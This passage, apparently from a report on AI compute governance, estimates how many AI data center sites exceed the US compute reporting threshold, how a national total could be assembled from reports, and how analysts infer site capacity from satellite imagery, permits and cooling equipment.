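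When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, all eight recorded sites above the line were in the United States. Microsoft's campus at Goodyear, Arizona, had crossed it four days earlier. Only Meta's site at Hillsboro, Oregon, with about 123,800 H100s, was also above the line when measured at 16-bit precision.

Most of the eight sites reached the line only when their buildings were counted together. Hillsboro had four buildings of 31,000 H100e each, and Amazon's 92,500 H100e at New Albany were spread over five. Only Colossus 1 and a building in Manassas, Virginia, run by STACK Infrastructure for an undisclosed tenant, appear to have reached the line with a single building. If each building counted as a separate cluster, the total would fall from eight to two. Buildings have grown since then. Epoch AI attributes about 123,800 H100e to Google's single building at Waltham Cross in England, and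 over 200,000 to one in Kansas City.

As of November 2026, at least 58 sites are above the line, 52 of them in the United States. The others are CoreWeave's site in Norway, Oracle's probable site in Indonesia, Google's site at Waltham Cross, a campus in Malaysia with an undisclosed owner, and two sites in China, which belong to Huawei and the data center company VNET. The count has doubled about every eight months since January 2025.

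The number of companies has grown much less. Ten named owners account for 48 of the 52 American sites, including 15 for Google and 14 for Meta, and undisclosed tenants occupy the other four. Between 10 and 14 companies therefore have a recorded American site above the line, which is still within the range that BIS gave in 2024. The number of facilities rose from three to 52, so a count of companies alone would have missed most of the growth.

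Existing sites account for a large part of the increase. Of the 53 sites above the line in the September records, 23 opened below it and crossed later, as their owners added buildings or chips. Osmium went from 40,600 to 155,600 H100e when Microsoft opened two more buildings in March 2025. A duty that applied only when an owner first acquired a cluster would have missed many of these crossings, so BIS was right to also ask for additions and changes.

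One of the two Chinese sites may not be above the line at 16 bits. The September records give the capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, as 117,000 H100e. A report from 6 November, listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, puts it at 7% of Colossus 2, which would be roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100e. That range is comfortably above the line at 8 bits but not at 16.

The worldwide total is certainly higher than 58. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that its 86 sites held 44% of global AI compute. If the other 56% were in sites of similar size, about 130 facilities in total would be above the line. The true number is probably lower, because Epoch AI has concentrated on the largest sites and the rest of the world's chips are more likely to be in smaller ones.

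### A wider survey of clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to count clusters rather than campuses. It covers 501 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, plus 225 older ones. A system qualified if it had chips suitable for training large models, stood on one contiguous campus, and had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it began operating.

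This threshold moves, and by the end of 2024 it had reached about 1,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025). The order's threshold was 50 times higher, so most systems in the dataset would never have had to be reported to BIS. The dataset includes them because it was meant to track the whole upper part of the market over time.

To find the systems, the researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "GPU cluster" and used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the names of possible systems from the articles. They added machines from public rankings, then looked up each one's chips, owner, location and opening date by hand. This method finds clusters that owners publicize, as governments and universities do, but it can miss those of a company that rents a building through an intermediary and announces nothing.

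Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5 times per year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every nine months. They fitted a trend to the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit arithmetic when they opened. The number of chips per system and the performance per chip each grew 1.6 times per year, so each accounted for about half of the growth. Hardware cost grew 1.9 times per year and power 2.0 times. Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, cost an estimated $7 billion and needed about 300 MW.

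Companies' share of the performance in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, as governments' share fell. The largest publicly owned machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of Colossus's performance. At 16-bit precision, that is less than half of the 10^20 line, so in practice only commercial sites are above it.

The paper's findings about power also lend some support to the count of zero for October 2023. Pilz and colleagues found that the first systems passed 100 MW, including cooling, in 2024. An H100 cluster at the line needs about 74 MW before cooling, so an undiscovered cluster above the line in 2023 is unlikely, because it would have been larger than nearly every system the researchers knew about.

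#### How much of the world the survey covers

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset includes 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025. They compared their total with public estimates of chip production and sales, and found that it covers about 10% of the relevant chips made in 2023 and 2024 and about 15% of the chips held by the largest companies. Coverage is better for the largest training runs, as the dataset includes about half of the systems that developers used for the 25 largest known runs.

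Coverage varies widely by owner and chip. Epoch AI estimates it at 43% for Meta, 20% for Microsoft, 10% for Amazon's cloud division and zero for Apple. It is between 20% and 37% for the H100, but less than 4% for Google's TPUs. The low TPU coverage is a serious problem for counting sites above the line, because Google now has more such sites in the United States than any other company.

These gaps also affect the paper's national shares. The United States has about 75% of the performance in the dataset (850,000 H100e) and China about 15% (110,000 H100e), while the European Union has 50,000 H100e. Missing TPUs make the American share too low. Missing Chinese systems make it too high, and the dataset contains only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Pilz and colleagues checked the national shares against other data and consider them robust, but with so many chips missing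 on both sides, I would treat them as accurate to within perhaps ten percentage points at best.

That margin is a rough judgment, not a figure from the paper, but the paper's own numbers vary by about as much. In its text, the American total is almost nine times the Chinese one. The H100e figures give a ratio of just under eight, and the 16-bit totals (9.1 x 10^20 OP/s for the United States and 1.9 x 10^20 for China) give less than five. The H100e figures use the shortest number format that each chip supports, which raises the totals for the Chinese systems in the dataset much less than for the American ones.

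Epoch AI's dataset is a poor source for counting sites above a fixed line. Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese systems and rounds their figures to one significant digit, so an entry of 10^20 OP/s could be anything from 0.95 to 1.5 x 10^20. It also creates a new entry whenever an upgrade raises a cluster's performance by more than 20%, so one growing site can appear several times. Epoch AI has retired the dataset and refers readers to its newer records of individual sites.

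### How fast the largest sites grew

xAI started converting a former Electrolux factory in Memphis into Colossus 1 on 24 April 2024. It had 25,000 H100s running there by 11 August and 100,000 by 2 September, so the site went from a construction road to twice the 8-bit line in 131 days. Under BIS's proposed quarterly schedule, a company that decided on such a project in late April would have told the government on 15 July, seven weeks before the cluster reached full size.

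xAI doubled the site to 200,000 chips by February 2025 and added 30,000 B200s that July, which brought it to about 276,000 H100e. Its successor, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis. Epoch AI estimated its capacity at 1,475,000 H100e on 30 November 2026, about 29 times the line. The growth from one record to the other works out as follows:

- 1,475,000 ÷ 100,000 = 14.75, which is 3.9 doublings.
- From 2 September 2024 to 30 November 2026 is 27 months.
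- 27 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 7 months per doubling.

Epoch AI got the same figure in June 2026, when it found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 launched.

The doubling time is sensitive to the end date. Three days earlier, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100e, which gives a doubling time of 7.7 months. The two estimates differ by 363,000 H100e, or seven times the reporting threshold.

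The starting point also affects the estimated growth rate. Pilz and colleagues found that Colossus in March 2025 had over 50 times the performance of Summit, a US government machine that was the leading system in January 2019. That is one doubling every 13 months, rather than every nine. Summit was unusually large for its time, so measuring from it understates the trend among the ten largest systems. Starting from Colossus 1 avoids this problem, because Papillion had the same capacity a month earlier, and starting from Papillion gives a doubling time of 7.2 months.

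The doubling time of seven months is shorter than the nine months in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* mostly because the two figures cover different owners and precisions. The nine-month figure is for all owners at 16 bits. For company-owned systems at the fastest available precision, Pilz and colleagues found growth of 3.0 times per year, or a doubling every 7.6 months, so the doubling time has changed little since then.

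Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more calculations per watt. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for IT power at one site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Colossus 2 needs 1,246 MW, nine times as much as Colossus 1 did with its first 100,000 chips, and has nearly 15 times the computing capacity. A reporting threshold in megawatts would therefore have captured new sites more slowly than one in operations per second.

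### When an ordinary new site passes the line

How many owners a fixed threshold will eventually cover depends more on the size of ordinary new sites than on the record-setting ones. The dated notes also make it possible to track that size. The table shows, for each site in the September 2026 records, its capacity when it first opened for AI work.

| Year of opening | Sites | Median capacity at opening (H100e) | Above the line at 8 bits | Above the line at 16 bits |
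|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 14 | 34,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 18 | 51,000 | 10 | 6 |
| 2026, to 4 September | 24 | 98,000 | 18 | 10 |

The median new site passed the 8-bit line in 2025, about a year after the first record holders did. Between 2024 and 2026 the median doubled roughly every 15 or 16 months, half as fast as the record. If that continues, the median will pass the 16-bit line around the end of 2026.

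These are still large sites by industry standards, because Epoch AI looks for large ones. To project when smaller systems will reach the line, we can use the minimum that Pilz and colleagues set for an AI supercomputer, which is 1% of the leading system's performance. A system of that size will reach the line when the leader has about 5 million H100e. Starting from Colossus 2's current size, the leader would get there around December 2027 if it doubled every seven months, or in spring 2028 if it doubled every nine. From then on, every new system that met their definition would be above the line at 8 bits.

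The arrival of Nvidia's Rubin chips points to a similar date. CoreWeave's site at Dalton, Georgia, has 28 MW of IT power and about 32,000 H100e from B300 chips. That power would support about 19,000 H100e with H100s, or about 81,000 with Rubins at the density Epoch AI projects for Narvik, which is well above the line. Epoch AI expects Narvik to open at the end of 2026 and another Rubin site, at Lordstown, Ohio, in March 2027. Sites of 20 to 30 MW should therefore start to pass the line during 2027, as Rubins become available to smaller buyers.

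At 16 bits, the same change of chips makes little difference. Dalton has about 32 exaFLOP/s at that precision now and would have about 37 with Rubins, a little over a third of the threshold. For the sites that open in 2027, the choice of precision therefore determines whether the reporting duty covers ordinary commercial data centers or only the large ones.

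## Adding reports up to a national total

A national total has to add up the capacities of sites, because a count of the 52 American sites above the reporting threshold gives a site of 51,000 H100e the same weight as one of 1.5 million. Whoever adds them up must first decide which clusters belong to the country, then correct the sum for clusters that appear twice, machines that don't run yet or no longer run, and everything too small to report.

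### Whose capacity to count

A country's compute can mean the machines on its territory, the machines its companies own, or the machines its companies use. Location determines which government can inspect a site or cut its power, and analysts can check it with satellite images. Ownership shows who bought the chips. Use shows who could train a large model, which was probably the main reason for the order.

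CoreWeave's cluster in southern Norway would count towards Norway's total if reports were added up by territory, and towards the United States' total if they were added up by ownership. If they were added up by use, it would count towards the United States' total if OpenAI rents it, but only towards Germany's if the tenant were a German company. Globaia's copy of the site records lists the cluster at 50,773 H100 equivalents and names OpenAI as the user, but marks that name as speculative.

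A site in Vineland, New Jersey, reverses the situation. Nebius, a cloud company headquartered in Amsterdam, owns 22,500 B300s at the site, or about 56,800 H100e, and Microsoft is the likely user. The table shows what the two sites add to the US total.

| Site | By territory (H100e) | By ownership (H100e) | By use (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, Norway | 0 | 50,800 | 50,800 if OpenAI is the tenant |
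| Nebius, New Jersey | 56,800 | 0 | 56,800 if Microsoft is the tenant |
| Added to the US total | 56,800 | 50,800 | 107,600 |

Renting within one country doesn't change that country's total. When Oracle rents a Texas cluster to OpenAI, the capacity is American under all three definitions. The totals differ only because of renting and building across borders.

BIS's proposed rule came closest to counting by ownership, but it was based on the legal entity rather than the parent company. If both companies hold their chips through local subsidiaries, the reports would have matched a territorial count for these two sites, though they could still have matched an ownership count for others.

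Ownership can also be hard to assign. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on its chip ownership data explains that a data center developer or outside investors may own part of the compute Epoch attributes to a technology company, often through a joint venture. Epoch credits rented compute to the cloud company that provides it and doesn't track which country the chips are in. Converting a national total by ownership into one by territory therefore requires separate information about sites. The calculations below count by territory because the public site records do.

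### Notices of additions

The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), applied to anyone who possessed a large cluster. If every owner had reported the capacity it possessed on a given day, the sum would have been the total capacity of large clusters on that day.

The proposed rule required a notice from a company that was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. These are events or projects, and reports of them measure additions. To get from additions to a stock, an official needs two more numbers:

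stock now = stock at the start + additions − removals.

BIS intended the January 2024 survey to supply the starting figure, but the survey went to model developers, so most other owners of large clusters would not have received it.

The rule also would not have required companies to report removals. In its Federal Register introduction to the rule, BIS wrote of reporting "additions, updates, or changes", which could include shutting a cluster down. But the binding text covered only "applicable activities", which did not include switching off chips or selling a cluster. If a cluster was sold, the buyer would have had to notify BIS because it was coming into possession of it, while the seller could truthfully have declared that it had nothing to report. After seven such declarations in a row, the seller could have stopped filing, and an official keeping a running total would still have counted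 the cluster under both companies.

Simply adding up the notices would have gone wrong even without any sales, because each quarterly notice looked six months ahead. Suppose a company plans to open a cluster of 60,000 H100e on 1 September and to add 30,000 H100e on the following 1 March:

- The notices of 15 April and 15 July both include the opening.
- The notices of 15 October and 15 January both include the expansion, if BIS treats an expansion as developing a cluster.
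- If BIS asks for the planned size of the cluster each time, the four answers are 60,000, 60,000, 90,000 and 90,000, which add up to 300,000 H100e.

The cluster has 90,000. The official can avoid the error by keeping only the latest figure for each cluster, but only if they know that all four notices concern the same cluster. The location would show this, but the rule's guaranteed follow-up topics included neither location nor capacity, so BIS would have had to add these two questions, the most useful ones, itself.

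### Duplicates, plans and retired chips

If both the owner and the user of a cluster report it, the national total counts it twice. This is most likely at the largest sites. According to Epoch AI, Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, which OpenAI uses, has 1,019,000 H100e, and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, has 818,000. Double-counting these two sites would add about 1.8 million H100e to the total, as much as 36 clusters exactly at the reporting threshold.

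Some rental chains are longer. Microsoft rents compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers, so an official could receive reports on the Vineland cluster from Nebius, Microsoft and one of Microsoft's customers. Keeping only one report per cluster avoids counting it more than once. A total by ownership would use the owner's report, and a total by use would use the final user's, divided up if several customers share the machines. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), a public tally of company clusters, likewise doesn't count tenants on top of the operators whose clusters they use.

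The compute used by the two largest renters gives an estimate of how large the error could be. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100e (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic's at 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million). Both companies own very little of the hardware they use, so nearly all of these 2.9 million H100e could have been counted twice. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled during 2025. If both companies had kept up that pace, their combined compute would have been over 7 million H100e by September 2026.

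Including planned capacity distorts the sum even more. In Globaia's copy, the 86 recorded sites had 13.9 million H100e on 1 September 2026. Their owners' building plans, as Epoch AI reads them, bring the total to 29.5 million by 1 March 2027, so a sum that included those six months of plans would have been more than double the working capacity.

Construction can also fall behind schedule. The same projections had the 86 sites reaching 17.9 GW of IT power by 1 December, up from 13.3 GW in September. Epoch AI's latest summary gives 15.7 GW, although it covers 99 sites. The comparison overstates the delay, because Globaia's *The Build-out* draws straight lines between dates and so counts part of a building's capacity in the months before it opens. But at most about half of the projected growth had occurred. Officials should therefore not count last quarter's plans as this quarter's capacity.

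The clearest way to separate operating capacity from planned capacity is to ask what was running on one fixed day, such as the last day of the quarter, and to put plans in another column. Chips that have arrived but aren't yet installed belong with the plans. This group can be large, since Epoch AI assumes a gap of one quarter between a chip's sale and its deployment when it infers which chips a new site contains.

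Retired chips matter much less, because so much of the stock is new. Epoch AI considers a lifespan of three to six years likely for an AI chip. The shorter end gives an upper limit on the correction. Suppose that by September 2026 owners had scrapped every Nvidia chip they bought between February 2022 and August 2023:

- Nvidia earned $11.3 billion from AI computing hardware and related software in the year to January 2023. At about $12,200 per A100, that is some 930,000 chips, or roughly 0.3 million H100e.
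- It earned $38.9 billion in the following year. Half of that, at about $30,000 per H100, is 0.65 million H100e.

The total is just under one million H100e worldwide. If three-quarters of those chips were in the United States, the correction would be at most 0.7 million H100e. The calculation leaves out Google's and other companies' older chips, but including them is unlikely to change the result much.

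Age alone is a poor reason to remove a chip from the total, though. Epoch AI found that recent chip designs stay in use for training the most advanced models for a median of 3.9 years after release, and owners can move them to easier work afterwards. Microsoft's Project Osmium still has 25,000 A100s on record, a type that Nvidia released in 2020. They make up only about 5% of the site's 155,600 H100e, so the total would be only slightly too high if Microsoft switched them off without telling anyone.

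### What lies below the line

The site records contain few small American sites. Three are below the reporting threshold and, on current plans, will stay there: SpaceXAI's cluster in Atlanta (11,470 H100e), CoreWeave's site at Dalton (32,239) and Microsoft's SAT14 in San Antonio (45,174). Together they have about 89,000 H100e, less than 1% of the recorded American capacity. Other sites may be below the threshold only until their owners finish building them, but even ten of those could add at most another 4%.

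That tiny share mostly reflects what Epoch AI looks for. It prioritizes sites by capacity, with a higher minimum in the United States than abroad, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It warns that many data centers under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. Such sites rarely make the news and are harder to spot from above.

However, many data centers under 100 MW would still exceed the reporting threshold. A cluster of B200s or B300s reaches it at 42 to 45 MW if the count uses 8-bit operations, so the reports would cover a 70 MW site filled with these chips. If the count uses 16-bit operations, the same chips need 84 to 90 MW to reach the threshold, and nearly all sites under 100 MW would fall below it.

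No source gives the share of American compute in sites below the line, but a rough estimate is possible at 8 bits:

1. The recorded sites held 13.9 million H100e in September 2026, an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The world total was therefore about 31.7 million.
2. Pilz and colleagues found that about 75% of the performance in their 2025 dataset was in the United States. If that share still holds, the American stock was about 23.8 million H100e.
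3. The recorded foreign sites had at least half a million H100e, which leaves about 13 million at recorded American sites, allowing for a few more foreign ones among the largest projects.
4. The remaining 10.8 million or so were in American sites that Epoch AI had not recorded.
5. Nobody knows how those divide at the line. If between a quarter and three-quarters were below it, and the 89,000 H100e at the three recorded small sites are added, the total below the line was between 2.8 and 8.2 million.

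On these assumptions, between 12% and 34% of American compute was in sites that their owners would not have had to report.

The upper part of that range seems unlikely. If the average small site had 15,000 H100e, which takes about 13 MW with B300s, the midpoint would require about 360 such sites in the United States and the top of the range about 540. Epoch AI mentions many organizations that could run them, including dozens of smaller AI cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, and national laboratories. But it also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and these companies tend to build large campuses. Some of the unrecorded capacity is probably at Amazon sites, in standard buildings that have no obvious cooling fans outside and can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. A share between 10% and 25%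 seems more likely than one above 25%.

The first step is the weakest because the coverage estimate is so uncertain. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. If coverage were 79%, the American stock would be about 13.2 million H100e and the records would already include nearly all of it, so the share below the reporting threshold could be as low as 1 or 2%. If coverage were 30%, the American records would be missing almost 22 million H100e, and the share below the threshold could approach half.

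### The formula with numbers

The corrections combine into one line:

S = R − D − P − X + B

S is the national stock, R the raw sum of the reports, D the duplicates, P the planned capacity, X the retired chips still in the reports, and B the capacity below the line. The lower bound uses the highest plausible values of D, P and X and the lowest value of B:

S(low) = R − D(high) − P(high) − X(high) + B(low)

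The upper bound does the reverse.

There are no reports to put into the formula, so the worked example uses an invented raw sum. It assumes that every American site above the line reported its working capacity on 1 September 2026 and six months of plans, that OpenAI and Anthropic also reported the clusters they rent, and that the official kept only the latest figure from each company for each cluster. On the midpoint estimate, American sites above the line had 18.3 million H100e. Adding the middle values of D, P and X gives a raw sum of 36.7 million.

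| Term (million H100e) | Lower bound | Middle | Upper bound | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, raw sum | 36.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 | assumed, built from the estimates above |
| D, duplicates | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | estimate of 2.9 million for end-2025; later growth assumed |
| P, planned | 15.5 | 13.0 | 10.0 | estimate for the 86 recorded sites worldwide; American part assumed |
| X, retired | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | estimated from Nvidia's revenue; lifespan and American share assumed |
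| B, below the line | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.2 | unrecorded capacity estimated; division at the line assumed |
| S, national stock | 15.3 | 23.8 | 31.9 | result |

The middle result is not evidence about the size of the American stock, because it only returns the 23.8 million that went into the example. The example does show how much error each gap in the reports causes. The raw sum is almost 5 million H100e above the upper bound, so publishing it uncorrected would have been worse than publishing a guess from the middle of the range.

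The bounds are wide partly because they assume that every error goes in the same direction, which is unlikely. If each report stated whether the sender owned or rented the cluster, what was running on the day, and what the owner had switched off, D, P and X would be known and only B would remain uncertain. The range would then shrink from 15.3–31.9 million to 21.1–26.5 million. In this example, about two-thirds of the uncertainty comes from this missing information and one-third from the reporting threshold.

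The first step should therefore be to ask the few companies that already report three more questions. This would improve the national total more than lowering the threshold, which would bring in hundreds of small owners.

The formula doesn't account for owners above the reporting threshold that don't report, either because the law doesn't cover them or because they break it. In a total by territory, the missing chips include those that foreign companies hold directly in the United States. The official would have to add these from another source and subtract clusters abroad that American companies had reported.

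### Peak and usable capacity

Both the order and the proposed rule measured theoretical maximum performance, so S is also a peak figure. The 23.8 million H100e in the example correspond to about 4.7 x 10^22 operations per second at 8 bits, which is more than any country could get from those chips in practice.

Part of the loss shows up in electricity use. Epoch AI estimates that the data centers it tracks use on average 60–80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. If the number of operations fell in the same proportion, the figure in the example would drop to 2.8–3.8 x 10^22 operations per second. The real figure is probably lower, because a chip waiting for data from its memory or from other chips still draws a good deal of power while calculating very little.

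A national total doesn't show how much computing power could be used for one job, because most sites have no known fast connection to each other. Training a model across five sites of 200,000 H100e each is much harder than training it on a million H100e in one place. Companies also use their chips to run finished models for customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for this and the other half for research and training. A government that wants to know how much training its companies could do next month would have to ask how much capacity they could take away from paying customers.

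Peak capacity is the right figure to collect, because utilization changes from week to week, companies measure it differently, and low utilization may only mean that a site is new. An official who needs usable capacity can discount the finished total, and should state the discount alongside it.

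## Estimating capacity from satellite images and permits

A cluster's owner can calculate its peak capacity from an invoice and a data sheet. Outsiders usually have neither, so they estimate how much heat the building's cooling equipment can remove, convert that into electrical power, and work out how many chips the power could supply. Epoch AI has published its version of this method in enough detail for others to repeat the calculation. SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it to companies.

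### Finding a site

Analysts need a lead before they can find a site in satellite images. Epoch AI's leads come from company announcements, news reports, social media posts, commercial databases and its own older list of GPU clusters. When its analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They identified the buildings as Amazon's because the buildings matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

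This dependence on leads limits what the method can contribute to a national total. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. The method will probably miss a site that no company, official or journalist has mentioned. A legal reporting duty would cover such a site if it were above the reporting threshold, because the owner knows where it is.

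Once analysts have a location, they look for three kinds of equipment that warehouses and factories rarely have together. Cooling units are rectangular, with fans on top, and stand on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside the building and have no visible fans. A substation, which connects the site to the grid, looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables in the United States but is often indoors in China and the United Arab Emirates. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

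Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of about ten meters per pixel, which is enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were finished. Recognizing equipment requires a resolution of about 50 centimeters, and counting the small fans on a cooling unit requires 30 centimeters or better. Analysts have to buy images this sharp from companies like Airbus and Vantor, and a recent one can cost several thousand dollars.

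### From cooling units to IT power

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. An Epoch AI researcher said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team often has little direct information about power, and that cooling is a useful clue to it.

The analysts first identify the type of cooling. A cooling tower evaporates water and has a few large fans, several meters across. An air-cooled chiller passes air over coils of refrigerant and has many small fans, such as the 24 on each unit at the Stargate site in Abilene. For each type, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of commercial products, hundreds in all. The models estimate a unit's cooling capacity from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space that the unit takes up. Two formulas then give the power:

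IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is somewhat above 1 because it includes heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to the power its computers use. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. Yearly averages can be much lower (Google's was 1.09 in 2025), but cooling equipment has to handle the hottest days.

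Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, which is separate from its older one at nearby Papillion, offers a check on the cooling estimate. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document separately lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which engineers can convert using industry standard values:

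- 144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 cooling tower tons
- 48,160 tons × 4,396 watts per ton ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. This is strong evidence that analysts can measure a tower's rated capacity from above, but it doesn't test the next step, which is estimating IT power from cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the record for the whole campus, gives each building only 79 MW of IT power. With a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2, the formula would give between 175 and 210 MW, so even a perfect count of the fans would have overstated the building's IT power by a factor of more than two. Google may have installed spare towers for hot days, breakdowns or more powerful future chips, and Epoch AI presumably has other reasons for the lower figure.

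### What permits and announcements add

Permits can show what a company plans to build, while satellite images show only what it has already built. In the United States, data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute the air. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough generators to cover the site's peak power, so multiplying the two numbers gives another estimate of total facility power.

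Estimating a data center's peak power use from the backup generators listed in its permits is becoming less reliable, because many of the largest AI data centers now have much less backup power than they use at peak. The permit application files are often more useful than the generator figures, since they can contain blueprints, the planned number of buildings, the address and the name of the facility's owner. Not every local government publishes these files, and they are often unavailable outside the United States.

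At Abilene, analysts had six estimates of total facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from companies' own figures and others from the cooling and chip models. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. Comparing estimates like this helps protect against relying on a single misleading document.

A permit also can't show whether a company obeys it. In 2024, the authorities allowed xAI to install 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis. Photographs from an airplane showed 35 there by April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An analyst relying on the permit at that time would have missed more than half of them. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

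The Federation also used Colossus 1 to test how well substations indicate a site's power capacity. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation, and a newer one nearby was roughly the same size, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's announcement of an additional 150 MW supports this. Estimates based on cooling equipment were much less precise at the same site. Epoch AI's ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. The site uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, which may explain part of the spread.

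The Federation's report usefully explains what each image can show, but it isn't an independent test of Epoch AI's method, because its author worked on Epoch AI's satellite annotations, including those for Colossus 1.

### From IT power to chips

Sometimes a company discloses how many chips it has installed. Analysts can then skip the cooling model and calculate the power directly:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

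The factor of 1.14 covers equipment outside the AI servers, such as network switches. Usually the chips are unknown and the calculation has to run in the other direction:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead accounts for the processors, memory and networking inside each server. The IT overhead is the same 1.14. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, the two overheads multiplied together come to about 1.74. Epoch AI also uses 1.74 for companies such as Google that build their own servers.

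Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, shows how the formula works. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts it at 369 MW of IT power in July 2026 and assumes that it runs on B200s. Nvidia rates each B200 in these racks at up to 1,200 watts, so the calculation is as follows:

- 1,200 watts × 1.74 = 2,088 watts per chip
- 369 MW ÷ 2,088 watts ≈ 176,700 chips
- 176,700 × 5 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 446,000 H100e

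The site record gives the same 446,000 H100e. None of this arithmetic is difficult, and the whole result depends on the choice of chip.

Analysts infer which chips a building holds mostly from the date it opened and from estimates of which chips its owner was buying at the time. They assume that Microsoft put B200s into buildings that opened in the second quarter of 2025, and that Google used a mix of two TPU generations in the first quarter of 2026.

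Epoch AI assigns 79 MW to each of the three finished buildings on Google's Omaha campus, but it estimates 40,000 H100e for the one that opened in April 2024, 48,000 for the one from November 2024 and 111,000 for the one that probably opened in June 2026. Two more 79 MW buildings should add about 304,000 and 401,000 H100e in 2028. A building's computing capacity therefore varies by a factor of ten depending on when Google fills it, though the buildings would look nearly the same in satellite images.

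The opening dates are also estimates. Analysts inferred the date for Omaha's first building from its roof having been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment for five. If Google had left the building empty for another year and then installed newer chips, the recorded computing capacity could be wrong by a factor of two or more, even if the power figure were right.

### How large the errors are

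Epoch AI's estimates were almost exactly right in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity. Its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures it had for comparison, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. But the analysts had adjusted the model using some of those same figures, so its errors at new sites are probably larger.

In another, more cautious estimate, 80% of IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Going by product specifications, errors could be even larger, because a cooling unit's real capacity can be twice or half the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it.

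For a single cluster, a factor of 1.4 makes a large difference near the 8-bit threshold of 50,500 H100e. If errors are equally likely in either direction, an analyst can be 90% sure that a site is above the threshold only if the estimate is at least roughly 70,700 H100e, and 90% sure that it is below only if the estimate is less than 36,000. Uncertainty about the chips widens this range.

The percentage error is usually smaller for a national total than for a single site, because overestimates at some sites offset underestimates at others. If the errors at the 99 sites in Epoch AI's late-November records were independent and all of this typical size, a rough calculation suggests that the estimate of their combined power would be within about 6% of the true figure four times out of five. Most of the remaining error would come from the few largest sites, since the top five have 28% of the power.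 Errors that affect every site in the same way don't cancel. For instance, if companies take six months to install chips and analysts assume three, the estimates for many new buildings will be too high at the same time.

Some mistakes are much larger than a factor of 1.4. When Epoch AI first analyzed Fairwater in Wisconsin, it mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers, and its model gave 1.5 GW, four times the site's current estimate of 369 MW. The analysts rejected the result as unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. If the 1.5 GW had been recorded as IT power for B200s, the site would have come to about 1.8 million H100e, and the American total would have been nearly 1.4 million too high.

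The analysts caught this error because it was absurd. A similar mistake that made a building seem twice its actual size might have gone unnoticed. As evidence for the current figure, Epoch AI lists images, company disclosures, official filings and information about chips, but not the cooling model.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Most of the company documents and permits that help correct such mistakes are American. China's data center capacity is harder to measure. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of it differ by a factor of 15, and attributed this partly to large companies that have never listed on a stock exchange and to sources that are mostly in Chinese.

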